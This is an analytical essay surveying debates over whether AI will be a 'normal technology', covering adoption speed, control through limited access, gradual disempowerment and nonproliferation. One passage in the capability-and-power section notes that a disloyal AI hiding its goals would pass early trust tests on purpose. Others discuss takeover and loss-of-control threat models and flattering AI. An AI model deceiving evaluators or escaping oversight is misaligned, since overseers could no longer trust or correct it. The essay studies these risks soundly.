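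Turning a method into a product is slow when mistakes have serious consequences. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess within hours by playing against itself, because losing a simulated game has no consequences. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software can drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data. This process took over two decades because developers could not safely make each round of testing much bigger than the last. Offices have a milder version of this problem. Much of what a firm's employees know is not written down, so an AI system may have to learn it on the job, separately in each firm.

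Adoption is slowest where errors are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier helped compile about 50 uses of software to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical techniques. Hospitals have good reason to be cautious. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis did well in the company's internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which gave away part of the answer during testing. Regulators often make such caution a legal requirement for medical devices and other risky products.

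Organisations also change slowly when nobody's safety is at stake. Electricity did little to raise factory productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened the first central generating station. The gains came once owners redesigned their factories around production lines, gave workers more autonomy and changed how they hired and trained them.

Automation also changes which work is valuable. When machines do a task cheaply, its price falls and people move to tasks that machines can't yet do. Narayanan and Kapoor expect those tasks to consist increasingly of telling AI systems what to do and checking the results, much as factory workers now program robots and deal with breakdowns. They prefer audits, monitoring that alerts a person when something looks wrong, and systems that stop safely when they fail. They don't want a person to approve every action, since this either wastes the benefit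 of automation or leads the person to approve everything without checking. They think market forces will push firms toward these controls, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business.

Market pressure only works if customers or regulators can trace the harm. The essay contrasts self-driving cars with social media. The cautious Waymo has outlasted Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit, whose safety failures contributed to their exits. Social media companies have faced much weaker consequences for the harms that critics blame on their recommendation algorithms, because it is hard to prove that a feed caused them. Harm from AI in much office work looks similarly hard to trace, since nobody may ever notice if a system gives a manager slightly bad advice for years.

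### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor focus less on AI's intelligence than on its *power*, its ability to change its environment. People have much the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, but better tools and knowledge now let them alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool, so they think it should be compared with people who use AI. Narayanan still defended this view eighteen months later, in The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026).

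The distinction between capability and power affects where to intervene. In the standard story of lost control, AI systems become more capable, their capability brings them power, and they use it against people. Those who fear superintelligence usually doubt that anyone can keep a very capable system from gaining power, so they rely on alignment to make a powerful system behave well. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead keep capable systems from gaining power. A bank, for example, decides what an AI system may access, and can extend that access gradually as the system proves reliable in less important work. A system that took instructions to absurdly literal extremes would fail at that work long before anyone trusted it with something dangerous.

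*AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the AI Futures Project's reply, agrees that such controls help while AI is close to human level but expects them to fail against superintelligence, much as a good password stops ordinary criminals but not a determined foreign intelligence service. Intelligence agencies have excellent computer security and still worry about whether their own employees are loyal. Gradual trust-building may not expose a disloyal AI system, because one that was hiding its goals would pass the early tests on purpose. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, and note that defenders can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to catch it. It is unclear how well these methods would work on a system much more capable than its examiners.

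They also think there are few real-world tasks at which AI will outperform people by as much as it does at chess. They predict that it won't do much better than trained teams with simple software at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Forecasting has an *irreducible error*, because chance limits how well anyone can predict, and they think the best human teams are already close to that limit. This prediction turns out to be largely wrong in Plan A, where voters rely on AI forecasters.

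The AI Futures Project sees no reason why the limit on forecasting ability should lie at the present human level, since forecasters have repeatedly beaten earlier records with better methods. Narayanan and Kapoor answer in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that human performance isn't fixed, because people also gain from better data, training and AI tools. They add that, unlike in chess, more calculation gives little advantage in forecasting. Including AI tools in human performance makes their prediction easier to defend but harder to test, because people who use AI share in any gain that AI makes. A fairer test would be whether people can still improve on the AI's forecasts. In chess, a person teamed with an AI can hardly do better than defer to it, and if that became true of election forecasting, the prediction would have failed. Persuasion is also hard to test.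 Even a chatbot that raised more money for charity than trained people would not refute the prediction, because people often give to charity willingly.

### Reducing uncertainty before acting on it

Narayanan and Kapoor don't think anyone can put a meaningful probability on an AI catastrophe. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and poker players can calculate odds from the rules, but AI catastrophe has neither a track record nor a precise model.

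"AI as Normal Technology" also distinguishes *speculative* risks, which further research might show to be zero, from risks that research can't rule out. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then effectively ruled out an impact. More observation won't settle the chance of a nuclear war in the same way. The paper classes catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk, like the asteroid.

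They therefore make reducing uncertainty a policy goal in itself. Governments would fund research into how criminals actually use AI, which researchers know surprisingly little about. They would also monitor how people use AI and where it fails, and tell researchers what evidence would help with policy decisions. When choosing between policies, they would count the evidence each would produce as a benefit. Open-weight models, for example, make it easier for outsiders to study risks, while a company that keeps its model on its own servers can more easily watch for misuse.

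The AI Futures Project objects that speculative risks cannot be clearly separated from ordinary ones. Forecasters disagree about nuclear war too, and on the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 runs from 16% to 40%. Waiting for proof can also be harmful. In early March 2020, some commentators played down the new coronavirus because predicting a global pandemic still required unproven assumptions, such as that the virus would spread equally fast outside China.

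The objection is a good reason not to treat an uncertain risk as zero, but it doesn't weaken the case for gathering evidence. Evidence is especially valuable in a long interim because there would be time to act on it. The two camps agree on much of this agenda, including transparency rules, independent audits and whistleblower protection.

### What emergency measures could cost

They disagree more about drastic measures. Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) calls a measure *extraordinary* if it responds to harm that hasn't happened yet, restricts people who wouldn't be responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking through emergency powers. Kapoor and Narayanan don't reject every such measure, but the more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification they want.

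Licences that restricted powerful models to a few organisations might help contain superintelligence. If superintelligence never came, they would still leave a concentrated market and a government with lasting power over what people may build and publish. Many products would depend on the same few models, so one flaw could expose all of them. The United States once tried to restrict encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and the executive eventually rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

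The AI Futures Project doubts that spreading a technology widely makes it easier to govern. It suggests that a government could tighten sanctions on terrorist groups more easily in a world with a few large banks than in one with thousands of cryptocurrencies. It adds that most real proposals target the largest companies and try to spare open-source projects. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the open models they favour could make a superintelligence harder to control.

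The choice therefore depends partly on how likely an intelligence explosion is. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil put the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median estimate for full automation is now 2040. Even a 20% chance would justify a temporary measure whose harms are moderate and easy to reverse. That chance is a much weaker argument for permanent government control over research, which would do its damage in the other 80% of cases.

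Narayanan and Kapoor recognise that slow adoption does not protect anyone from misuse, because an attacker can use AI without first reorganising a company. They propose resilience as the response to misuse.

### Who sets the pace of adoption

The AI Futures Project argues that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious institutions, while the least cautious ones determine the pace. In 2025, the social network X released an untested update to its chatbot Grok, which then called itself "MechaHitler" and described raping the chief executive of its parent company. X briefly took Grok down, and millions of people then went back to asking it factual questions.

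The other prominent example is Donald Trump's tariffs of April 2025. Their formula made little sense, but four of the most popular AI models produced it when people asked how to calculate a tariff policy. The government denied having used AI but would not say who had done the calculation, so it is plausible but unproven that the formula came from AI.

If true, it would show how easily officials can use AI in a major decision. A hospital that buys a sepsis predictor needs meetings, a contract, technicians and training, but an official can open a chatbot in a browser, perhaps against office policy, and use its answer the same afternoon.

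*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* responds to these examples only in general terms, arguing that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can release a product to hundreds of millions of people at once, but the product's effect depends on how many use it, for how long and for what. Narayanan and Kapoor also explain why AI seems to spread faster than it does. In the 1990s, computers were expensive, so people had years to hear about the internet and try it at work before they had to decide whether to buy one. New AI features reach everyone immediately, so people keep having to decide whether to use them, even if they mostly decide not to.

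The original essay described a similar failure, Microsoft's erratic early Bing chatbot, as not highly consequential. That description may also fit Grok's failure, but it would not fit a national tariff policy.

### How many people use AI, and how deeply

Both camps cite adoption statistics, which differ mainly because they measure different things. The figures in the table date from about 2024 and 2025.

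| Group | Share | What counts as use | Cited by |
|---|---|---|---|
| American adults | 40% | Any use of generative AI | Narayanan and Kapoor |
| American working hours | 0.5% to 3.5% | Hours of work with generative AI | Narayanan and Kapoor |
| ChatGPT users | Under 1% | A "thinking" model on a given day, almost a year after release | *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* |
| Doctors | About 12% | Asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis | *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* |
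| Doctors | 76% | ChatGPT for clinical decisions | AI Futures Project |
| Legal professionals | 79%, up from 19% a year earlier | AI adoption | AI Futures Project |
| Programmers | 62% | AI help with coding | AI Futures Project |
| Government employees | 51% | AI daily or several times a week | AI Futures Project |

The first two rows come from the same study, which estimated that generative AI had raised labour productivity by between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points. Both ends of that range correspond to a gain of about 25% for each hour of work with AI:

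3.5% of hours × 25% = 0.875%.

Thus 40% of adults can use AI, and it can be quite useful to them, while the whole economy gains less than 1%. The same study found that generative AI reached 40% of adults within two years, whereas personal computers took three years to reach 20%. But a computer was a major purchase and a chatbot is often free, so the comparison makes AI adoption look faster than it was.

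The two figures for doctors are too far apart to be measuring the same behaviour. "Clinical decisions" covers much more than diagnosis, and neither figure measures how often a chatbot changed a patient's treatment. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is sensible to get a second opinion even from unreliable AI, because it may catch an error and the doctor still decides. They add that malpractice law and professional codes discourage doctors from handing over the decision. These safeguards are weaker when a patient asks ChatGPT instead of a doctor, which the AI Futures Project says some Reddit users already advise.

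Use of thinking models rose dramatically after OpenAI's GPT-5 began choosing the right kind of model automatically. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that products matter as much as capabilities. It also shows that a single update can remove some barriers to adoption, whereas rebuilding factories took decades.

The AI Futures Project said that its adoption figures were the lowest they would ever be. That is probably right, so they likely understate use in late 2026. The broader economy still looked ordinary in spring 2026. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson asked whether AI is normal. He found that American growth was average and unemployment was below 5%, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. Thompson agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about the economy but not about the dangers.

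National averages matter less to the AI Futures Project's argument, which depends on AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and know their own products well. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic suggests that adoption there is already deep. In 2025 the American defence department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies, a step that *AI 2027* had forecast for late 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their essay, which is a serious gap in an argument about how cautiously institutions behave.

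So each camp is measuring adoption in the right place for the question it is asking. Adoption in clinics, law firms and ministries will determine how soon most people's lives change, while adoption in a few laboratories could determine how soon superintelligence arrives.

### What would change the authors' minds

In Asterisk, both camps define *strong AGI* (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do almost everything people do, at least as well as the best people, but faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed if anyone develops and deploys strong AGI within a decade, which nobody had done by December 2026.

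They also admit in their guide that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop that would drive an intelligence explosion. But they expect obstacles outside the laboratory to keep even that from leading to superintelligence. Anthropic's acceleration is a step toward recursive self-improvement, though people still take part in the research.

According to a comment on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Narayanan would significantly revise his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. Epoch's tests of professional work suggest that AI is still too unreliable for this, although running errands is easier than research. In 2025, both camps thought that AI might still fail to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029.

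Some expectations the two camps shared now look wrong. They agreed that AI would not work on its own for long periods before strong AGI, and that it would probably still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan criticised Google's claim that its agents had built an operating system for about $900. But in the same piece, published in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, they acknowledged "mounting evidence" of agents working almost autonomously for very long periods on certain tasks.

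Then, in November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI #196*. Because a person took part, the proof is not a clear case of independent discovery by AI, and it fits Narayanan and Kapoor's picture of people working with AI. Even so, the two camps' shared forecast for 2029 now looks much too cautious.

None of this is evidence against slow diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor said in 2025 that they expected gradual effects even if capabilities advanced rapidly, and that neither a breakthrough nor a disappointing model should change anyone's mind about that. But slow adoption is also weak evidence of how capable AI can become. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on LessWrong, criticises their essay for inferring that AI is continuous with earlier technologies from the claim that its effects arrive gradually.

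Their confidence that people can control AI depends much more on the second claim than their economic forecast does. They say themselves that a reader can consistently accept the economic argument without the safety argument. The evidence as of late 2026 supports accepting only the economic one. Most workplaces will probably change slowly, but governments shouldn't count on AI remaining easy to control in the meantime.

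## The case that gradual harm can itself be decisive

Plans built around a decisive moment treat job losses and misuse as less serious than an AI takeover, on the assumption that societies can recover from them. Two papers dispute this. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that many smaller AI-caused harms could weaken society until a modest shock destroys it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their institutions without any shock, because the institutions would no longer need them. If either argument is right, humanity could lose its future during a long interim before anyone builds superintelligence.

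### Ord's single event

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord treats an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event" and excludes a series of events that are bad when added together. The philosopher Kasirzadeh takes this as the standard view and calls its AI version the *decisive* hypothesis, in which a superintelligence abruptly causes the catastrophe. Under the rival *accumulative* hypothesis, each small disruption leaves society less able to absorb the next. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where no single emission does much harm.

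A catastrophe can be decisive without being sudden. A slow process also has a point after which nobody can reverse it, and the people living through it may not notice when they pass that point. The collapse Kasirzadeh describes would still be a point of failure in Ord's sense, but most of its causes would be years old, so a government that prepared only for the final shock would start too late.

### How Kasirzadeh's collapse happens

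Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040, called the "perfect storm MISTER" after the harms it combines: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and eroded trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In it, AI has spread into almost every device and office. Personalised propaganda is so common that public debate barely works, and people who are influenced once become easier to influence again. Criminals have turned badly secured household devices into networks that attack power grids. Small laboratories with little expertise use AI to design pathogens. Democracies as well as dictatorships watch their citizens, who censor themselves in response.

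Automation has also eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and companies have blocked the taxes that would fund a basic income. The richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Trade has split into an American and a Chinese bloc, each with its own technology and currency.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash financial markets that automated trading had already made unstable, and the crash sets off riots. Years of disinformation have left people unable to agree on what is happening or whom to believe, so they resist efforts to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks, whose small errors had been tolerable in normal times, begin to fail badly. Governments are too busy at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

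Each link is plausible, but whether the harms accumulate in the first place depends on how fast institutions repair them. Suppose, purely for illustration, that AI adds 5 points of damage a year on a scale where 100 means collapse, and that institutions repair a fraction *r* of the existing damage each year. The damage then levels off at

5 / *r*.

If institutions repair 20% a year, the damage never exceeds 25 points, and a collapse would take a shock of 75 points. If they repair only 5%, the damage reaches about 64 points after twenty years and keeps rising towards 100, so a shock of 36 points would be enough by then. In these terms, Kasirzadeh's central claim is that the harms lower the repair rate, because a society that distrusts its news and its courts is slower to fix anything. Kasirzadeh doesn't estimate how strong this effect is, and calls for simulations and for research into early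 warning signs.

The scenario doesn't test the claim very well. The final shock is supposed to be modest, but a simultaneous attack on three continents' power grids might bring down even a healthy society, so it is unclear how much the earlier damage contributes to the collapse. The economic assumptions are also extreme for a long interim, since losing 40% of jobs is close to the level of unemployment that would count as transformative.

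The step from collapse to *permanent* collapse is weaker still. Kasirzadeh answers the objection that earlier civilisations fell without ending humanity's prospects by arguing that the modern world is far more tightly connected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. That explains why a collapse would spread everywhere but not why the survivors could not rebuild, and the world did recover from the pandemic. Kasirzadeh also offers a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which the accumulated harm ends in a catastrophe that is not existential, and the scenario supports that version much better.

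### Six claims about losing influence

Kulveit and colleagues describe a process that could end just as badly while the lights stay on and the economy grows. Their argument has six parts:

1. Economies, states and cultures currently produce results that broadly suit people, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems on course explicitly, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and also implicitly, because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
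3. If AI supplies the work and thought instead, people lose some of both kinds of influence, and the results can drift away from what they want.
4. Where these systems already reward harmful behaviour, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so people who lose influence over one will find it harder to keep influence over the rest.
6. If the losses go far enough in several systems at once, people will no longer be able to command resources or change the outcome. They might not even be able to keep themselves alive.

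This account requires only that managers, officials and customers keep choosing AI because it is cheaper or better, not that AI systems plot against people or that any single advance is transformative. An employer who refuses to use AI will tend to lose business to one who uses it.

The argument depends mostly on the second claim. People tend to credit elections and laws for making governments serve them, and to overlook how badly governments need their populations. Nobody has seen a modern state that could do without its population, so it is hard to know how much of governments' good behaviour comes from that need.

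### How the need for people could fade

Companies need workers, who can quit or strike, and customers, most of whom live on wages. If AI did nearly all the work, most people would lose their bargaining power as workers and much of their spending power. Companies would then have less reason to make what those people want.

A state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Rulers who depend on a productive population have a selfish reason to pay for schools and hospitals, and to give people some say in return for their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by AI profits to *rentier states*, which live mainly on income from oil or other resources and often give their citizens less representation. AI could also replace the officials and soldiers who might otherwise refuse an order.

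Norway stayed a democracy after it found oil, which suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government doesn't depend on its citizens for revenue. But Norway's government still needed Norwegians to staff its ministries and police. A fully automated state would not, so Norway is weaker evidence that democracy would survive in such a state.

Culture has also depended on people. Beliefs that led their followers to starve or have no children tended to disappear with them, so the cultures that lasted kept people alive and productive. If AI systems exchanged ideas with each other, wrote most of what people read and talked to them as companions, harmful beliefs could spread without this check.

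Losses in one domain then spread to the others. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend some of the profit on lobbying against rules that protect jobs and on persuading people that automation is good for them. Weaker rules allow more automation, which brings more profit. Attempts to help can also shift the burden onto another system. For example, a government might replace lost wages with benefits, which would make people more dependent on the state at a time when it was coming to rely on them less.

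Proposals that do this are common. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper, proposes a type of company, the "A-corp", as a legal form for AI agents, and considers the objection that these companies could come to control much of the economy. It answers that governments could tax them and give the money to people who lose their jobs, while people would keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. That may be true, but it assumes that voting would work as well as before, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt.

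Kulveit calls this kind of reply a *shell game*, after the street trick in which the ball always seems to be under another cup. Someone who works on economics trusts the state to fix the economic problem, while someone who studies the state trusts voters or culture to constrain it. Each assumes that the solution lies in a system they know less about. Kulveit also thinks that some people flinch from the argument because their careers and funding depend on other ways of thinking about AI risk. The shell game criticism is useful because anyone can check whether it applies to a proposal. The claim about flinching is harder to assess, and one reader suggested more simply that people hear a short summary of the argument and find it unlikely.

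### Relative and absolute loss

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative* disempowerment, in which people's share of wealth and influence shrinks, from *absolute* disempowerment, in which they can no longer get what they need. The first can happen without the second, because a smaller share of a much larger economy may still make people richer than they are today.

In the economy, relative loss would mean that people lived in comfort while most activity served purposes they neither chose nor understood. Absolute loss would mean that they could no longer afford land and energy because AI could use both more profitably. In politics, relative loss might be a parliament that approves laws AI has drafted and explained. Absolute loss would be a state that no longer protected its citizens and that they could not change. People could still enjoy a culture made mostly by AI. It would become an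 absolute threat only if it turned them against their own interests or survival.

Losing relative power may not be bad. Matthew Barnett, commenting on the forum post that accompanied Kulveit's *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), points out that the aristocracy lost relative power in the industrial revolution, yet individual aristocrats did not necessarily live worse, and most other people gained. He adds that AI systems may have interests that deserve consideration too. The analogy is helpful but incomplete, because the aristocrats still lived under laws that everyone around them also needed. People with only a small share of power among AI systems might not have that protection.

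*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a stricter test, under which people are permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic means of getting it back. Dependence alone doesn't qualify, since people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the rules. A tax office that could no longer work without AI would be dependent, but the government would not be disempowered if it could still retrain staff and replace the system within a few years. Showing that people hand many decisions to AI therefore doesn't establish the existential claim unless they are also unable to take those decisions back.

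### What if every AI serves its user?

Several critics in the paper's online discussion think the argument fails if alignment succeeds and each AI reliably serves its user. Before approving a new way of running a company, a shareholder could ask their AI whether shareholders would lose control, and vote against the change if so. A minister could do the same. Ordinary selfishness would lead people to protect their own power without any grand agreement. Many people might still lose their jobs, but some people would remain in charge.

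Davidson, who objected to Plan A because of its growing stock of chips, makes a similar case in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. A few dominant states and AI companies would have perhaps a few dozen leaders in total. Davidson finds it hard to see how they could all lose control, since they would have truthful advisers and strong reasons to cooperate. Davidson therefore thinks the gradual disempowerment argument is mainly a reason to fear concentrated power, and guesses that a future in which alignment is solved but everyone loses power is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

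Kulveit replied in the discussion that critics need to specify whom the AI would be aligned to. If a government's AI systems served the government as an institution, officials would gradually end up just approving the systems' output. If the systems served the president personally, the country would be moving toward dictatorship. Kulveit also thinks that formal authority is a poor guide to real power, and that leaders often serve their institutions more than they direct them. For example, English kings once had a large say over customs duties and could spend the revenue. Britain's tax authority still collects the duties in His Majesty's name, but the king has almost no say over them.

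Another commenter corrected the history, noting that English kings lost their power in open conflict. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I after a civil war, and James II lost the throne when he tried to defy Parliament again. The example shows that a title can outlast the power behind it, but it is poor evidence that power can be lost unnoticed.

A better reply to the critics is that competition may penalise organisations that keep people in control. One organisation might tell its AI to make it as powerful as possible by the end of the week, while a rival gives the same instruction but adds that its people must stay in charge. If the extra condition is any handicap, the first organisation will pull ahead, possibly with no people left in control of it. The critics answer that an aligned AI could compete just as hard on its owners' behalf and hand them the proceeds afterwards, so keeping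 people in ultimate control would be almost no handicap.

Much therefore depends on whether human control weakens an organisation once or continually. An organisation that loses 2% of its strength once is still only 2% behind its rivals after twenty years. If it loses 2% relative to them every year, it ends up about a third behind (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). Supporters of the paper expect the loss to continue, partly because checking that an AI system is trustworthy may always be slow and expensive. The critics expect AI to become good enough at alignment research to remove most of the loss.

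Davidson also argues that people can respond to gradual problems as they emerge, whereas a coup or a takeover might leave no time. This is a strong reason not to treat gradual and sudden harms as equally urgent. But people respond only to problems they recognise, and each step towards a gradual harm could look sensible to whoever takes it. One of the paper's co-authors suggests that some leaders would knowingly accept a bargain in which they stay rich and powerful for a century and their AI then does as it pleases. Every leader who accepted would put pressure on the others.

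To test the objections, Davidson wrote the strongest case for the other side. In this scenario, there are about twenty leading AI companies and several rival blocs of countries, and AI does not seek power but serves people's interests imperfectly. Customers prefer AI that flatters them, companies stop selling versions that give unwelcome warnings, and people adopt ideologies that make the arrangement seem admirable. Davidson found this case more convincing than expected but still thought changes on that scale were unlikely.

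The critics are probably right that concentrated power is the likelier outcome, but only a few dozen people would hold that power. Davidson accepts that this could happen without a coup, if the powerful let markets and politics take their course, and for most people the result would be close to what Kulveit and colleagues describe. A long interim also weakens the critics' hope of good advice from AI, because today's models do badly on vague, long-range questions, such as whether a reform will weaken parliament in fifteen years.

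### Could people live from property?

Davidson objects on economic grounds that people can lose all their wages and still receive income from what they own. If AI systems earned nothing, all income would go to the human owners of capital. If they earned wages, competition among easily copied workers might push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, leaving the AIs nothing to save. Governments could also tax AI earnings at more than 50%. Barnett similarly points to retired people, who live comfortably on savings, investments and benefits, and notes that the law already protects each individual from the far greater power of everyone else.

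Even if AI systems could own property, they might need a very long time to own more than humans do. Suppose they start with 1% of all capital and their holdings grow 3% a year faster than everyone else's. They would have 1.8% after twenty years and would need about 155 years to reach half. If their holdings grew 30% a year faster, they would reach half in under 18 years, but a gap that large would require explosive growth. During a long interim, AI ownership of the economy is a minor worry compared with how ownership is divided among people.

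Kulveit's reply focuses on the protection of property. Buying a share of the whole economy is difficult while technology is transforming it, because much of the new wealth may come from companies that no ordinary fund holds. Property rights also last only as long as a state enforces them. A population that lived entirely on investments or tax-funded payments would have nothing to fall back on if the state took that income away, though Americans and Britons tend to regard property rights as very stable. A co-author says that a pensioner who loses a pension might starve, while people who lose their savings when they can still work won't.

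The same co-author notes that securities law has kept most Americans and Canadians from investing in leading private AI companies, even when they have good advice. Another participant answered that the law restricts AI systems at least as much, so it gives the advantage to the people who are allowed to invest. This seems right, and it is another reason to expect concentrated wealth.

Culture raises the same question of who controls whom. Davidson expects people with money to decide what culture AI produces, because they pay for it. Kulveit objects that culture shapes what people want to buy. He gives the example of anonymous social media accounts that influence what Elon Musk thinks but are run from abroad by people with very little money. Davidson replies that people would own the AI systems producing the culture. But the owners might be competing companies that profit from whatever holds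 attention, as many companies already do.

A further objection rests on the fact that societies already support many people who do no paid work, such as children, retired people and those too ill to have a job. But most voters have such people in their families or expect to need the same help one day, and the support comes from a majority who work, pay tax and can vote. It is therefore weak evidence about a society in which hardly anyone works. It is much more reassuring for a long interim, when most adults would still have jobs.

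Property therefore seems able to keep humans as a group in possession of the economy for a couple of decades, but it doesn't help households that own almost nothing.

### Which steps could begin before transformative AI

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of both papers, notes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The most serious outcomes Kulveit and colleagues describe require AI that can replace people in nearly everything, which a long interim rules out, but some of the earlier steps require much less capable AI.

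| Step | Replacement of people it needs | Strength in a long interim |
|---|---|---|
| Employers in general stop needing workers | Nearly complete | Weak, because people move to the tasks that remain |
| The state stops needing taxpayers | Nearly complete | Weak |
| AI outbids people for food, land and energy | Nearly complete | Very weak |
| Culture turns against human survival | Nearly complete | Very weak |
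| AI companies and their owners gain political influence | Partial | Strong |
| Officials approve work they can no longer check | Partial, one office at a time | Strong |
| AI supplies much of what people read and watch | Partial | Strong |
| Rulers need fewer soldiers and police to obey them | Complete, but only in a few organisations | Moderate |

A rough calculation shows why the comparison with oil states fails early on. Suppose a government gets half its revenue from taxes on wages, AI replaces a tenth of all paid work, and the government taxes the resulting profits at the same rate. The share of revenue from wages then falls from 50% to 45%, so the government still has strong reason to want a healthy, educated workforce. Replacing half of all work would cut that share to 25%, but by then AI would be close to transformative.

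Even partial replacement can change who has influence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with fully autonomous systems. These teams still need their human members, who may become more valuable, but the people they outcompete lose bargaining power. At this stage, influence moves from some people to others, which fits Davidson's version of the argument.

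Individual offices can reach the later stages long before the economy as a whole does. If a benefits agency replaces most of its caseworkers, it may lose the people who could tell when the system was wrong, even though the agency employs a tiny share of the country's workers. The legislature might keep full legal authority over the agency but have nobody left to ask how it makes decisions. Whether that loss becomes permanent depends on how hard it is to rebuild the skills.

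The armed forces are the most worrying case. Soldiers' willingness to disobey is one of the last protections against a leader who ignores courts and elections, and automating the military could remove it. Because people on active duty make up less than 1% of the American workforce, a government could automate much of the military with almost no visible change in national figures on jobs or AI use.

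## Whether to restrict dangerous AI or adapt to its spread

Gradual harms give a society time to notice what is going wrong, but deliberate misuse might not, because someone who wants to shut down a power grid can use a capable model on the day they obtain it. Governments can try to keep such models away from dangerous people (nonproliferation) or prepare for the time when those people have them (resilience). Nonproliferation might only have to work for three years if superintelligence were three years away, but it would have to work for twenty in a long interim.

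### The case for restriction

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, also argue for nonproliferation. Helen Toner summarises the argument in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* before disagreeing with it. Advanced AI could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new biological weapon, and there are enough terrorists that some would try. Nobody can reliably stop such attacks today, and a single success could kill thousands or even millions of people. Hendrycks and colleagues would therefore keep dangerous models out of terrorists' hands indefinitely by tracking chips, guarding the parameters of trained models and building in safeguards against misuse.

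Thompson gives another reason to doubt that the usual defences will be enough. New technologies normally start an arms race between attack and defence that settles into a new balance. According to Kapoor and Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Thompson thinks AI is different because its dangerous abilities emerge unplanned, and even its developers don't know which will come next. Thompson therefore seems to favour letting the government block the sale of products the government considers too dangerous, but doesn't specify the rules. The point about unknown abilities is good, because nobody can prepare for a threat they haven't identified.

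Releasing a model's weights is also irreversible. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute lists what the maker permanently gives up, including the power to ban users and improve the safeguards. If a government delays a release by mistake, it can allow it later, but it can't undo a release. This seems to be the strongest argument for restriction, and it holds whether or not superintelligence is near.

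Defenders can use open models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to help defend against an attack by OpenAI's model. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic of open release, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

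### Toner's adaptation buffer

Toner accepts that misuse could be catastrophic but thinks indefinite nonproliferation is the wrong goal. A government can try to control the *frontier*, meaning what the most advanced models can do, or a *fixed capability*, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. The best models keep getting more expensive to train, so a government can monitor the frontier by watching a few huge data centres. A fixed capability gets cheaper every year until almost anyone can afford it. Misuse is a fixed-capability problem because a terrorist needs only a model good enough to help with the attack.

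Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium each year. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up investigating anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on AI would likewise become more intrusive and less effective.

Toner would instead treat the time it takes freely available models to catch up with the best ones as an adaptation buffer. During that time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. They can train the operators of critical infrastructure, build the best models into defensive software and plan how to recover from an attack. A government can lengthen the buffer by having companies keep new models private for longer, or by testing for dangerous abilities earlier. Toner therefore supports restrictions that give defenders more time to adapt, and objects only to relying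 on them permanently.

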